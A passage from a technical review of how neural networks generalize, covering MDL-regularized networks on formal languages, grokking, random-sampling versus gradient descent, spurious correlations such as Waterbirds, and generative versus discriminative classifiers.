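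*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) measures |H| by writing each weight as a fraction and encoding its sign, numerator and denominator. A whole number with k binary digits takes 2k + 1 bits, because the code also marks where the number ends. The weight 2/5 takes 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 bits. The weight 0.1 (1/10) also takes 13, but 0.02234 (1,117/50,000) takes 57.

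Standard regularizers penalize the size of the weights rather than the information in them. L1 regularization penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, and L2 regularization, a close relative of weight decay, penalizes the sum of their squares. Both penalize a weight of 0.02234 less than a weight of 0.1, although 0.02234 contains more information. In principle, a network could store a whole training set in the digits of a few small weights with almost no penalty.

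### Why the true grammar loses on a finite sample

Reizinger and colleagues used the simplest test language in these experiments, aⁿbⁿ, in which each string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. Each a is followed by another a with probability 0.7 and by the first b with probability 0.3. After the first b, a predictor can predict the rest of the string with certainty only if it has counted the a's.

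In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 500 such strings. They report that the exact grammar needs 1,531.8 bits for this sample, which implies that a b followed 27.9% of the a's instead of 30%. A network that counted perfectly but gave b a probability of 0.279 after each a would need 1,529.1 bits. Fitting other accidents of the sample would reduce the total further. If the longest string has 20 a's, for example, a network that is certain of a b after the 20th a needs 1.7 fewer bits for that string, but it can no longer accept any longer one. The true grammar therefore does not minimize the training loss, and a perfect optimizer would move away from it.

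MDL counters this because an exception usually takes more bits to describe than it saves. Fitting a fixed number of probabilities to chance patterns in the sample saves roughly the same total number of bits whatever the sample size, while a wrong rule adds bits for each string that exposes it. More data therefore helps standard training as well, but only with mistakes that the data expose often enough.

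### A hand-built counter

Lan and colleagues built an LSTM with three hidden units that predicts aⁿbⁿ exactly. One number in its memory goes up by one for every a and down by one for every b, and the network predicts the end of the string when this number reaches zero. They then trained networks of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings. These varied the amount of data, the starting weights, and common methods for limiting overfitting, including L1 and L2 regularization, early stopping, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

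The best trained network handled every string correctly up to 72 a's, although its training strings had at most 21. At 73 a's, its count had drifted enough that it accepted a string with one b missing. Over all lengths up to 1,500, it correctly predicted 77.3% of the symbols that a perfect counter can predict with certainty. Lan and colleagues chose this network by its loss on strings with 22 to 71 a's, which may partly explain why it worked up to about that length.

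The training loss barely reflects this failure, because strings with 73 or more a's make up only 0.7⁷³ of the language, or about one in 200 billion. The hand-built network and the trained one both had an average loss of 0.358. A network trained without early stopping had a slightly lower loss, 0.357, but an accuracy of only 65%.

L1 and L2 regularization heavily penalize the exact network because it uses weights of 127 to push its internal gates almost completely open or shut, which keeps its count from drifting. L2 penalizes a weight of 127 over 16,000 times as much as a weight of 1, while the MDL code encodes it in 19 bits instead of 7. The exact network had an MDL score of about 3,900 bits, compared with 5,900 for the best trained network. Of the objectives tested, only MDL ranked the exact network first.

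Some of this advantage may come from round weights rather than from counting. Gradient steps leave weights with many digits, and Lan and colleagues rounded these only to fractions with denominators up to 1,000. Coarser rounding might have shortened the trained network's description considerably without changing its behaviour. The same problem affects their check that the exact network has a better MDL score than its neighbours. They moved its roughly 100 weights along two random directions, and almost any move turns round weights into long fractions. A wrong network with round weights would probably pass this check too. The experiment still shows that standard objectives do not favour the exact counter even when the architecture can represent it.

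### Evolving networks with MDL

The length of a weight's code jumps when the weight changes slightly, so gradient descent cannot minimize it. Abudy and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead. It keeps a population of small networks and repeatedly picks a few at random, replacing the worst of them with a randomly changed copy of the best. A change can add or remove units and connections, or alter weights and activation functions. The researchers put an exact network into the starting population and ran the same search with different objectives. For aⁿbⁿ, the searches ended with these networks:

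| Network | Bits for the network | Bits for the training data | Total | Test loss above optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact network | 139 | 1,532 | 1,671 | 0% |
| Selected with MDL | 139 | 1,529 | 1,668 | 0.1% |
| Selected with L1 | 460 | 1,498 | 1,958 | 0.2% |
| Selected with L2 | 600 | 1,515 | 2,115 | 11.4% |
| Selected with only a size limit | 430 | 1,488 | 1,918 | 13.0% |

The L2 network encoded the training data in 17 fewer bits than the exact network, but took 461 more bits to describe. MDL kept a network with the original description length but slightly different probabilities. The number of bits it uses to encode the training data matches a probability of 2/7, or 0.286, for the first b, which is closer to the sample's 0.279 than the true 0.3 is.

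The L2 network's test loss was originally infinite because the network gave some correct symbols a probability of zero. Abudy and colleagues replaced each zero with 10⁻¹⁰, so each such symbol adds 33 bits to the loss. A smaller constant would have raised the 11.4% figure. The gap is about what one would expect if the network gave one valid string in a hundred a probability of zero.

For this language, the gap also depended on letting the search change the architecture. When only weights and biases could change, L2 and MDL both ended 0.1% above the optimum. On harder languages, L2 did worse than MDL even with the architecture fixed. With two kinds of nested brackets, L2 ended 11.2% above the optimum, while MDL reached the optimum. On a small fragment of English, with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep", L2 ended 39.3% above the optimum and MDL 0.8% above.

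All of these networks came from a search without gradients, so removing gradients is evidently not enough to find the true rule. With only a size limit, evolution produced networks with test losses up to 39.4% above the optimum. This fits Kumar and colleagues' expectation that evolution toward a fixed target would have its own problems, although Abudy and colleagues measured predictions rather than internal organization.

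MDL can also simplify too much. In the architecture search on two kinds of brackets, it replaced the exact network, which took 579 bits to describe, with one that took 327. The shorter network's test loss was 2% above the optimum, and it took 8.8 more bits to encode the 500 training strings, but the 252 bits saved on the network more than made up for that. If the extra encoding bits grew in proportion to the number of strings, the exact network would have the lower total only with about 29 times as much data. So MDL favours the true process only when there is enough data to offset the length of its description.

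Abudy and colleagues separately started gradient descent from exact networks for three of the languages. Training moved all of them away from the exact solution, and their test losses ended 0.1% to 5.0% above the optimum. The larger increases came with L1 and L2 regularization, whose penalties pull weights away from their exact values. Without regularization, the loss rose by at most 0.2 percentage points. A network could still fail to count correctly on long strings after such a small rise, since Lan and colleagues' trained network miscounted with no visible effect on its loss.

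It is unclear how well MDL would scale. Each genetic search used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, on networks far smaller than any in practical use, while the gradient runs took less than an hour on a personal computer. The searches also started with the exact networks, although earlier MDL searches had discovered some of them. Abudy and colleagues suggest looking for a substitute for MDL that gradient descent can minimize. They have not tested MDL on transformers.

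### Rewarding compressible activations

Sheppard and colleagues' unified factored organizer (UFO) also rewards compression, but it compresses a network's activations instead of its weights, and it works with gradient descent. The organizer is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. It receives the activations of the main network, which trains to minimize

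task loss + λ × reconstruction error,

where λ sets the strength of the regularizer. The main network can therefore lower its loss by producing activations that the autoencoder can compress. The researchers first rescale the activations to a standard size, so the main network gains nothing by simply shrinking them.

The autoencoder trains at the same time, but only on the activations it already reconstructs best, often 10% of them. If it trained on all of them, it would gradually adapt to the irregular ones, and the main network would be under less pressure to change.

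Sheppard and colleagues tested a per-neuron version, which compresses one neuron's activations across all inputs, and a per-layer version, which compresses a whole layer's activations for one input. When they trained networks to draw the Picbreeder butterfly, the per-neuron version compressed each neuron's 65,536-pixel image into two numbers. Both versions could produce more regular and symmetric neuron images than ordinary training of the same architecture. But the results varied with the random starting weights, and both networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

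The regularizer directly rewards something close to regular neuron images, so these images are weak evidence that a network represents each part of the butterfly once. The per-neuron version also produced many redundant neurons. If these are separate copies of one feature, the representation is still fractured. Weight sweeps like those on the skull would help settle whether they are.

The grokking results are less circular. Sheppard and colleagues used Power and colleagues' task of filling in the missing half of the division table modulo 97, and counted the steps until a network solved 99% of the missing entries. With weight decay alone, the median across eight networks was 98,000 steps. Adding the fastest version of the organizer, which compressed individual attention weights across problems, reduced the median across another eight to 8,000, a speed-up of about 12 times. The other versions,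 also tested on eight networks each, gave speed-ups of 2 to 7.5 times.

The median time to grok rose from 8,000 to 38,000 steps when the autoencoder trained on all the attention weights rather than selectively. In the fastest version, using an autoencoder with fixed random weights kept seven of the eight networks from grokking in time. The per-layer versions with fixed random weights still grokked two to three times sooner than networks trained with weight decay alone. Some of the benefit may therefore come from any narrow bottleneck, whether or not it has learned what regular activations look like.

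The factor of 12 also depends on the baseline. Sheppard and colleagues chose a weight decay strength at which grokking reliably took about 100,000 steps, but tuned the organizer by trial and error. Stronger weight decay might have narrowed the gap. Counting steps leaves out the extra computation the autoencoder needs at each step. Without weight decay, the same version of the organizer reduced the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, but two of the eight networks did not grok within four million steps.

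All eight networks with weight decay alone also grokked, so on this task the organizer made networks generalize sooner but was not needed for them to generalize. The speed-up suggests that a preference for compressible activations favours the general solution over memorized answers, at least when the general solution is as regular as modular division. It does not show that the finished network is better organized than an ordinary network that has grokked, or that the organizer would help when an easy surface statistic already predicts most of the data.

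### Drawing weights at random

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, trained networks without gradients. Their guess-and-check method draws every weight at random, keeps the network if it classifies all the training images correctly, and otherwise draws again. They used it to train a network with more than 10,000 weights to tell two kinds of image apart, using 2 to 32 training images. The method is impractical for larger sets because a fit becomes too rare. If a network's answers were coin tosses, an average of one draw in 65,536 would fit 16 images, and one in 4.3 billion would fit 32.

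This network can fit all the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. Yet the guessed networks classified new images about as well as SGD-trained networks with a similar loss. To explain this, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which says that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up far more space than those that do not. If so, a training method would not need to favor solutions that generalize, because most of the solutions it could reach would generalize well.

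Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues had studied a similar question with 10,000 training images in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They compared SGD with Bayesian sampling, which here means producing each possible set of answers with the same probability as guess-and-check would. Guess-and-check is infeasible with so many images, so they estimated these probabilities with a method that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. They also trained a million networks with SGD to tell odd from even handwritten digits.

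With 100 test images, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of answers. SGD and Bayesian sampling concentrated on the same few of them. A few tens of sets accounted for 90% of the probability under each method, and 97.7% of the SGD results were sets that Bayesian sampling also produced. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for Bayesian sampling. Mingard and colleagues conclude that most of the bias toward functions that generalize is present in the architecture, and that SGD makes only smaller differences.

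The match is somewhat less surprising than the number 10³⁰ makes it seem. Errors on different images were nearly independent, so the two methods may agree on whole sets of answers mostly because they misclassify any given image about equally often. The comparison also covers only ordinary test images, not images unlike the training data.

### What gradient descent adds

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the result of the guess-and-check comparison depends on the starting weights. They trained networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights drawn between −1 and 1, as in the original study, SGD classified 83.6% of new images correctly and guess-and-check 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess-and-check did not improve, because scaling a layer's weights in these networks changes the size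 of the outputs but not which class scores highest.

With large starting weights, the network is very confident as soon as it classifies the training images correctly, so the gradients become tiny and training effectively stops. With smaller starting weights, SGD keeps moving the boundary between the classes away from the training images. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check, accuracy improved in almost every case.

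By these figures, the architecture and the training images alone raise accuracy from 50% to about 83%, and SGD adds another 13.5 points. Gradient descent therefore has a substantial bias of its own, but it is not the only reason these networks generalize. Peleg and Hein also found that extra width helped SGD but made little difference to guess-and-check, while extra depth made guess-and-check worse and did not help SGD.

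In one simple setting, gradient descent is provably necessary. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, study networks that reconstruct a table of numbers from fewer measurements than the table has cells. This is possible only if the table has a simple structure. For example, suppose the first row is 1, 2 and the second is 3 and an unknown number. If the second row must be a multiple of the first, the unknown number is 6. Without that constraint, it could be anything.

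Earlier work had proved that gradient descent can recover such structure. Alexander and colleagues prove that guess-and-check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than a random network that ignores the data. In a very wide random network, each cell of the table is a sum of many random terms and the cells are almost independent, so the known cells give almost no information about the missing one. As the network gets deeper, however, guess-and-check improves and eventually becomes perfect, because multiplying many random tables tends to produce one with a simple structure. The proof for depth covers only networks without activation functions, which may be why it disagrees with Peleg and Hein's experiments.

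Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that random sampling can work for ReLU networks. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d can reproduce the true function. Now draw a larger network, of width W and depth D, at random from all those that fit n examples. Apart from constants and logarithms, its error rate is at most about

wdWD / n.

The small network fits inside the large one in very many ways, so large networks that compute nearly the same function as the small one fill much of the available space. For a small network of width 10 and depth 3 and a large one of width 1,000 and depth 10, the bound starts to be useful at roughly 300,000 examples, although the large network has about nine million weights. A weaker version of the result holds even if some of the training labels are wrong. The bound grows with the large network's width, which is consistent with Alexander and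 colleagues' finding that width hurts random sampling when data are limited.

This gives a reason to expect that networks will often agree with a simple generating process even if the training method does not favor simple functions. But the agreement holds only for most inputs of the kind seen in training. A network that stops counting correctly at 73 a's would easily satisfy the bound, because strings with that many a's almost never occur.

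### Evolution strategies still follow a slope

Evolution strategies train a network by estimating the gradient. They change the weights at random, measure how each change affects the score, and move the weights toward the changes that helped. For example, suppose the loss is (w − 3)² and w is 1. The loss is 3.61 at w = 1.1 and 4.41 at w = 0.9. Dividing the difference by 0.2 gives −4, which is exactly the slope at w = 1. *Non-linear PCA via Evolution Strategies* (2026) also describes the method as an approximation of the gradient from random differences. We can therefore learn little from networks trained this way about what would happen without gradients.

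Evolution strategies could still be useful for training with a different objective. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) points out that they can optimize objectives that have jumps, because averaging over random changes smooths the jumps out. MDL is such an objective, so evolution strategies might be able to train larger networks on it than a genetic algorithm can handle. According to *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), evolution strategies are already competitive with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, for fine-tuning language models, but can make the models lose earlier abilities.

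*Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training* (2025) first searches for useful internal activations and then trains a network by gradient descent to produce them. For the skull, one could similarly train a network to reproduce the evolved network's neuron images as well as its picture. If that worked, it would show that SGD can reach the orderly solution but does not find it from the picture alone.

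### What each comparison isolates

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What changed | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abudy and colleagues, genetic search | Language, training strings, search method | Penalty on the network | Loss on new strings |
| Sheppard and colleagues | Task, architecture, gradient descent | Regularizer on activations | Neuron images, steps to grokking |
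| Peleg and Hein | Architecture, training images | SGD or random sampling | Accuracy on new images |
| Mingard and colleagues | Architecture, training images | SGD or estimated random sampling | Answers to 100 test images |

The random-sampling studies compare networks' outputs, not how the networks compute them. This leaves open whether SGD causes fractured representations, since the two skull networks produce nearly the same output despite their different representations. The volume argument might even imply that fracture would occur without SGD. There are probably many more ways for a network to draw a symmetric picture with two separate halves than with one shared part, so most random networks that reproduce the picture would be fractured too. Random sampling could never match all 65,536 pixels of the skull, but a symmetric black-and-white picture of a few pixels might be small enough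 to test this.

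## Robustness of classifiers under changed data

A network that relies on a surface statistic does well only while the statistic holds, so researchers change the data to find out what a network relies on. Most of this work uses image and text classifiers. Standard classifiers often lose accuracy when backgrounds or fine details change, even when their internal activations contain the features they need. Training a network to model the whole input instead of only its label has reduced this loss of accuracy on several tests, but not all.

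### Birds on the wrong background

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a widely used test called Waterbirds. Its pictures show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. A network must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training pictures, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. In the test pictures, half of each kind appear on each background.

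The background is a spurious feature, which predicts the label only in the training data. The bird is the core feature, which predicts the label wherever the task is the same. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of pictures like those in training but wrong on every waterbird on land. Average accuracy on such pictures would hide this failure, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the network is least accurate.

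Sagawa and colleagues' standard network scored 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst group. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. The network classified every training picture correctly, so it had probably memorized many of these exceptions instead of learning to recognize the bird.

A much stronger penalty on large weights lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.3%. This penalty, called weight decay, can help a network replace memorized answers with a rule, as it did for modular addition, but here a network with small weights could fit most pictures using the background and misclassify the exceptions. When Sagawa and colleagues combined the same penalty with an objective that minimizes the loss of the worst group, worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6%. That method requires someone to know the spurious feature in advance and label the groups.

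A network can do well on Waterbirds without learning the process behind the pictures, because it only has to ignore the background. Richens and Everitt's theorem, by contrast, derives a causal model from good decisions under changes to every variable.

### Fine detail

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, ran an early test of this kind on convolutional networks (CNNs), which look for the same small patterns all over an image. They changed the statistics of photographs while keeping the objects recognizable. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies carry fine detail. One filter removed the high frequencies, and another removed a random 10% of all frequencies. They trained networks on each version of CIFAR-10 and tested them on every version. A network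 with 200 layers made these errors:

| Training images | Original test images | Low frequencies only | Random frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low frequencies only | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Random frequencies removed | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three versions | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The low-frequency images contain enough information for classification, since a network trained on them made only 7.1% errors. The network trained on the originals made more than three times as many, so it must have relied partly on fine detail that the filter removed. Increasing the depth from 92 to 200 layers barely helped, as the largest gap in the table was about 28 points at both depths.

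Jo and Bengio concluded that deep networks tend to learn surface statistics rather than abstract concepts. The table supports a weaker conclusion. The network trained on the originals classified 77% of the low-frequency images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so much of the information it used remained after filtering. Training on all three versions nearly eliminated the gap in accuracy. Jo and Bengio suspected that this produced only a superficial tolerance of these filters, but testing that would require a filter not used in training.

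### Texture and shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether people and networks classify images by shape or by texture. They combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and asked people and networks to classify 1,280 of these images. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, chose it 22.1% of the time.

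The training data can explain this preference. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels cannot use an object's overall shape, but its top five predictions included the right category for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape 81% of the time. It was also more accurate under almost every kind of image distortion they tried, but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

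In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the claim about texture. They point out that the mixed images contained the second object's contours and colours as well as its texture, and that these also covered the background. People also gave their answers by clicking on icons of object shapes, which may have made them favour shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut images into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys small shapes such as an ear or a wheel. People kept 98% after smoothing and 76% after shuffling. The same architecture trained with newer methods kept 62% after shuffling, so the weakness came largely from the training. That comparison may overstate the benefit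 of the newer methods, because some of them alter training images in ways that resemble shuffling. The smoothing also left some texture in the images.

The two studies agree that older networks relied on local patterns more than people do, but disagree about which patterns. Both cues are features of the animals themselves, such as an elephant's skin or a cat's pointed ears, so they are not spurious in the way the Waterbirds background is.

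### A network can contain the right feature and outvote it

A network can fail under a shift even if it has learned the core feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a standard network on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. The network could recognize the birds but gave the background too much weight. Its score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so a misleading background could outweigh a correctly recognized bird.

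They then retrained only the last layer on a small set of pictures with balanced backgrounds, which raised worst-group accuracy to 92.9%. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that training on the worst group, as Sagawa and colleagues did, also helps mostly by weighting existing features better rather than by learning better ones.

These Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet, which may be where they learned to recognize birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained other networks from scratch on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with an easy digit above a harder object. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a linear probe could identify the harder object almost as well as a network trained on that object alone. When the digit always matched, the probe still came close to that network on items of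 clothing, but not on cars and trucks. A few exceptions are therefore often enough for a network to learn both the easy feature and the harder one.

The remedy has limits. *Freeze then Train* (2022) argues from theory that standard training learns the core feature only if it is much less noisy than the spurious one. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that retrained networks remained susceptible to spurious features in medical data. On Waterbirds, most methods lose worst-group accuracy when the mix of species in the rarest group changes, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), so a method can handle the shift it was designed for and still fail on a related one.

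### Learning the input from the label

The classifiers so far are discriminative, meaning that they learn p(y | x), the probability of a label y given an input x. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the input given the label, and applies Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x).

Since p(x) is the same for every label, a generative classifier picks the label with the largest p(x | y) p(y). In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) compared generative and discriminative classifiers on five standard benchmarks whose test data differ from the training data.

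The image classifiers were diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. For each of 100 samples of random noise added to a picture, the model estimated the noise twice, once given the label "waterbird" and once given "landbird". The label with the smaller average error was the answer. The text classifiers were transformers trained to predict the words of a comment from a label token placed in front of it and the words so far. At test time, each label was tried, and the one that made the comment most probable was the answer.

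They expected this to prevent gradient starvation. A discriminative network can stop learning once it can classify most of its examples from the background. A generative network has to keep learning, because its loss on the bird's pixels stays high however well it predicts the water.

Li and colleagues measured the gradients on CivilComments, a set of online comments that a classifier labels as toxic or not. In the discriminative network, the gradients on comments that fit the spurious correlation quickly vanished. In the generative network, they stayed high and rose slightly. This confirms that the generative network keeps receiving a training signal, but it doesn't show that the network learns the core feature from it, because a network can always make a training example more probable, for instance by memorizing it.

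### Results on five tests

All the classifiers in the main comparison were trained from scratch, and none of the methods received group labels. The task in CelebA is to predict whether a celebrity has blond hair, and very few of the blond people are men. In Camelyon17, the training images show tissue from three hospitals and the test images show tissue from a fourth. In FMoW, the training and test sets are satellite images from different periods.

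| Test | Standard training | Best other discriminative method | Generative | Ordinary accuracy, standard and generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% | 88.8%, 96.8% |
| CelebA, worst group | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% | 92.4%, 91.2% |
| Camelyon17, unseen hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% | 95.2%, 98.3% |
| FMoW, worst region | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% | 51.1%, 62.8% |
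| CivilComments, worst group | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% | 90.6%, 79.8% |

The generative classifier had the highest accuracy under every shift. Its half-point lead on CelebA is effectively a tie with balancing the number of blond and non-blond examples. On CivilComments, it beat the best alternative by 3 points but lost about 10 points of ordinary accuracy. Some of that gain could come from labeling more comments toxic, which raises accuracy on toxic comments and lowers it on harmless ones.

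The Waterbirds result is the most striking but needs the most careful interpretation. If ordinary accuracy on Waterbirds reflects the training proportions, a rule based only on the background would score 95%, more than the standard network's 88.8%. In that case, the standard network had not learned even the background well. Both methods were trained from scratch on only 4,795 pictures, so the comparison partly measures how much each can learn from little data. Kirichenko and colleagues' pretrained network reached 92.9%, well above the generative classifier's 79.4%, but only after they retrained its last layer on balanced pictures.

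### Do other differences explain the gap?

The image classifiers differed in size and architecture as well as in their objective. The diffusion model had 395 million weights, and the smallest discriminative network had 26 million. Li and colleagues tried larger discriminative networks, which did no better on Waterbirds, but these still differed from the diffusion model in architecture.

Their test on CivilComments is better controlled because both classifiers used the same transformer with the same number of weights. The classifier that learned to predict the label from the text had a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%, and the one that learned to predict the text from the label had 61.4%. Learning to predict the text without knowing the label, and then the label, gave 35.4%. The benefit therefore came from modelling the text separately for each label, not from modelling text in general.

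The diffusion model also used an encoder, already trained on images from outside the diffusion model's training data, to compress each picture before processing it. When Li and colleagues replaced the encoder with a simple compression method fitted only to the training pictures, accuracy at the unseen hospital rose from 90.8% to 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. They conclude that the encoder has no consistent effect across datasets. On Waterbirds, however, it accounts for over a third of the diffusion model's 47-point lead over standard training.

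Generative classification also takes much more computation. With two labels and 100 noise samples per label, classifying a picture requires 200 runs of the network instead of one, and Li and colleagues call the current amount of computation impractical. But since both kinds of classifier train by gradient descent, the results still suggest that much of the reliance on spurious features comes from the training objective rather than from gradient descent itself.

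### Both objectives have the same ideal answer

With unlimited data and perfect training, the two methods would give identical answers, because Bayes' rule turns the true p(x | y) into the true p(y | x). The ideal answer also uses the background. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and an image shows a bird on land whose appearance makes it ten times as likely to be a waterbird. A land background is 19 times as likely with a landbird as with a waterbird (95% against 5%). The odds of a waterbird are therefore 10 to 19, a probability of 34%, so the ideal predictor calls it a landbird. If the bird's appearance favours a waterbird by 1,000 to 1, the probability is 98% and the background no longer changes the answer.

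So a generative classifier has no built-in mechanism for ignoring spurious features. It can do better under a shift only if it learns the core feature sooner or more accurately and that feature is reliable enough to outweigh the others.

Li and colleagues show this with an example simple enough to calculate. The label y is +1 or −1. The core feature follows a bell curve centred on y with standard deviation σ. The spurious feature equals yB 90% of the time and −yB otherwise, where B sets its size. About a thousand other features are noise. They compare logistic regression, a discriminative method, with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a generative method that models the features in each class as a bell curve.

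With σ = 0.15, the core feature alone separates the classes almost perfectly. LDA gave almost no weight to the spurious feature after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. Until then, logistic regression did much worse than LDA on the minority of examples in which the spurious feature points to the wrong class, although its ordinary accuracy was about the same.

With σ = 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and minority examples. The weights LDA would learn from unlimited data explain why. Each weight is the difference between a feature's class averages divided by its variance within a class. For the core feature, this is 2/σ², which is 89 when σ = 0.15 but only 5.6 when σ = 0.6. The spurious feature has class averages of ±0.8B and a variance of 0.36B², so it raises or lowers LDA's score by 4.4, whatever the value of B.

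For a minority example with label +1 and core feature x, LDA's score at σ = 0.6 is

5.6x − 4.4.

This is positive only if x is above 0.8, which happens 63% of the time. The true log odds subtract only log 9, or 2.2, and give the right answer 84% of the time. LDA overweights the spurious feature because it models that feature, which takes only two values, as a bell curve. Logistic regression makes no assumption about how the features are distributed and would approach the correct weights with enough data. A generative classifier can therefore do worse than a discriminative one because its model of the input is wrong, while the discriminative one doesn't model the input at all.

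Li and colleagues also varied the size of the spurious feature and the amount of noise, using 32 training examples. With little noise, logistic regression did better on both ordinary accuracy and accuracy on minority examples, and with a lot of noise LDA did better on both. In between, logistic regression had better ordinary accuracy and LDA did better on minority examples, as on CelebA and CivilComments. The researchers could match the real datasets to these cases only after seeing the results, so the example offers an explanation but does not yet predict which method will do better on a new dataset.

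### Modelling the input is not modelling its causes

The process behind Waterbirds picks a bird, picks a background that matches it 95% of the time, and pastes the bird onto the background. A model that represented these steps separately could change 95% to 50% and immediately handle the test pictures. But p(x | y) describes only the combined result. A network can learn it accurately without separating the bird from the background, and p(x | y) doesn't show which parts of the picture will stay linked to the label when the data change. A 2024 workshop abstract for *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* described the features that generative classifiers learn as "both causal and spurious". The published version replaces "causal" with "core", which is closer to what the experiments tested.

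Spurious correlations can also affect what generative models produce. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) trained small diffusion models on artificial data in which the conditioning variables were strongly correlated. These correlations heavily influenced the standard model's output for combinations of conditions unlike those in training.

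*Chroma-VAE* (2022) had already reported that a generative model alone does not prevent a classifier from using spurious features, and that networks tend to encode such features with very little information. Its remedy is to train a generative classifier that confines the spurious feature to a small part of its internal representation, then train a second classifier on the rest of that representation.

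The most direct challenge to Li and colleagues' explanation is *Generative vs Discriminative?* (2026), an ICML workshop paper. The paper compared text classifiers based on BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, on film reviews with artificial cues and on CivilComments. When the spurious cue was easy to use, purely generative classifiers had competitive average accuracy but substantially worse worst-group accuracy. The same pattern appeared in controlled experiments with networks of matched capacity, so size does not explain the result. The paper concludes that generative classifiers are "not inherently shortcut-averse".

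This contradicts Li and colleagues' title if it is read as a general claim, but not necessarily their measurements. In their example, the generative method also relies on the spurious feature if the core feature is too unreliable. The amount of data may also matter. *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025) found that large generative text classifiers did better than a discriminative one when labelled examples were scarce, and that this advantage shrank as the data grew. Li and colleagues' results fit this pattern in the two clearest cases, where their generative classifier did far better on Waterbirds, which has 4,795 pictures, and tied on CelebA, which has roughly 160,000.

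### Deliberate attacks are a different test

An attacker deliberately looks for inputs that the network gets wrong, whereas a new hospital or background changes the data without targeting the network's errors. Researchers have attacked programs that play Go in this way. For images, the attack is usually an adversarial example, a picture altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify it. Jo and Bengio took such failures as a sign that networks had not learned abstract concepts.

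Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed another explanation, that networks use features that predict the label well but are easy to alter. They call a feature f useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, where the label y is +1 or −1. The feature is robust if this average stays positive after an attacker changes each input x by a small permitted amount δ, chosen to make y·f(x + δ) as low as possible. A feature with an average of 0.5 is useful, but it is not robust if an attacker can lower that average by 0.7.

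To test this, they altered photographs from CIFAR-10 very slightly until a standard network assigned them to a different class, then labelled them with that class. A picture that looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

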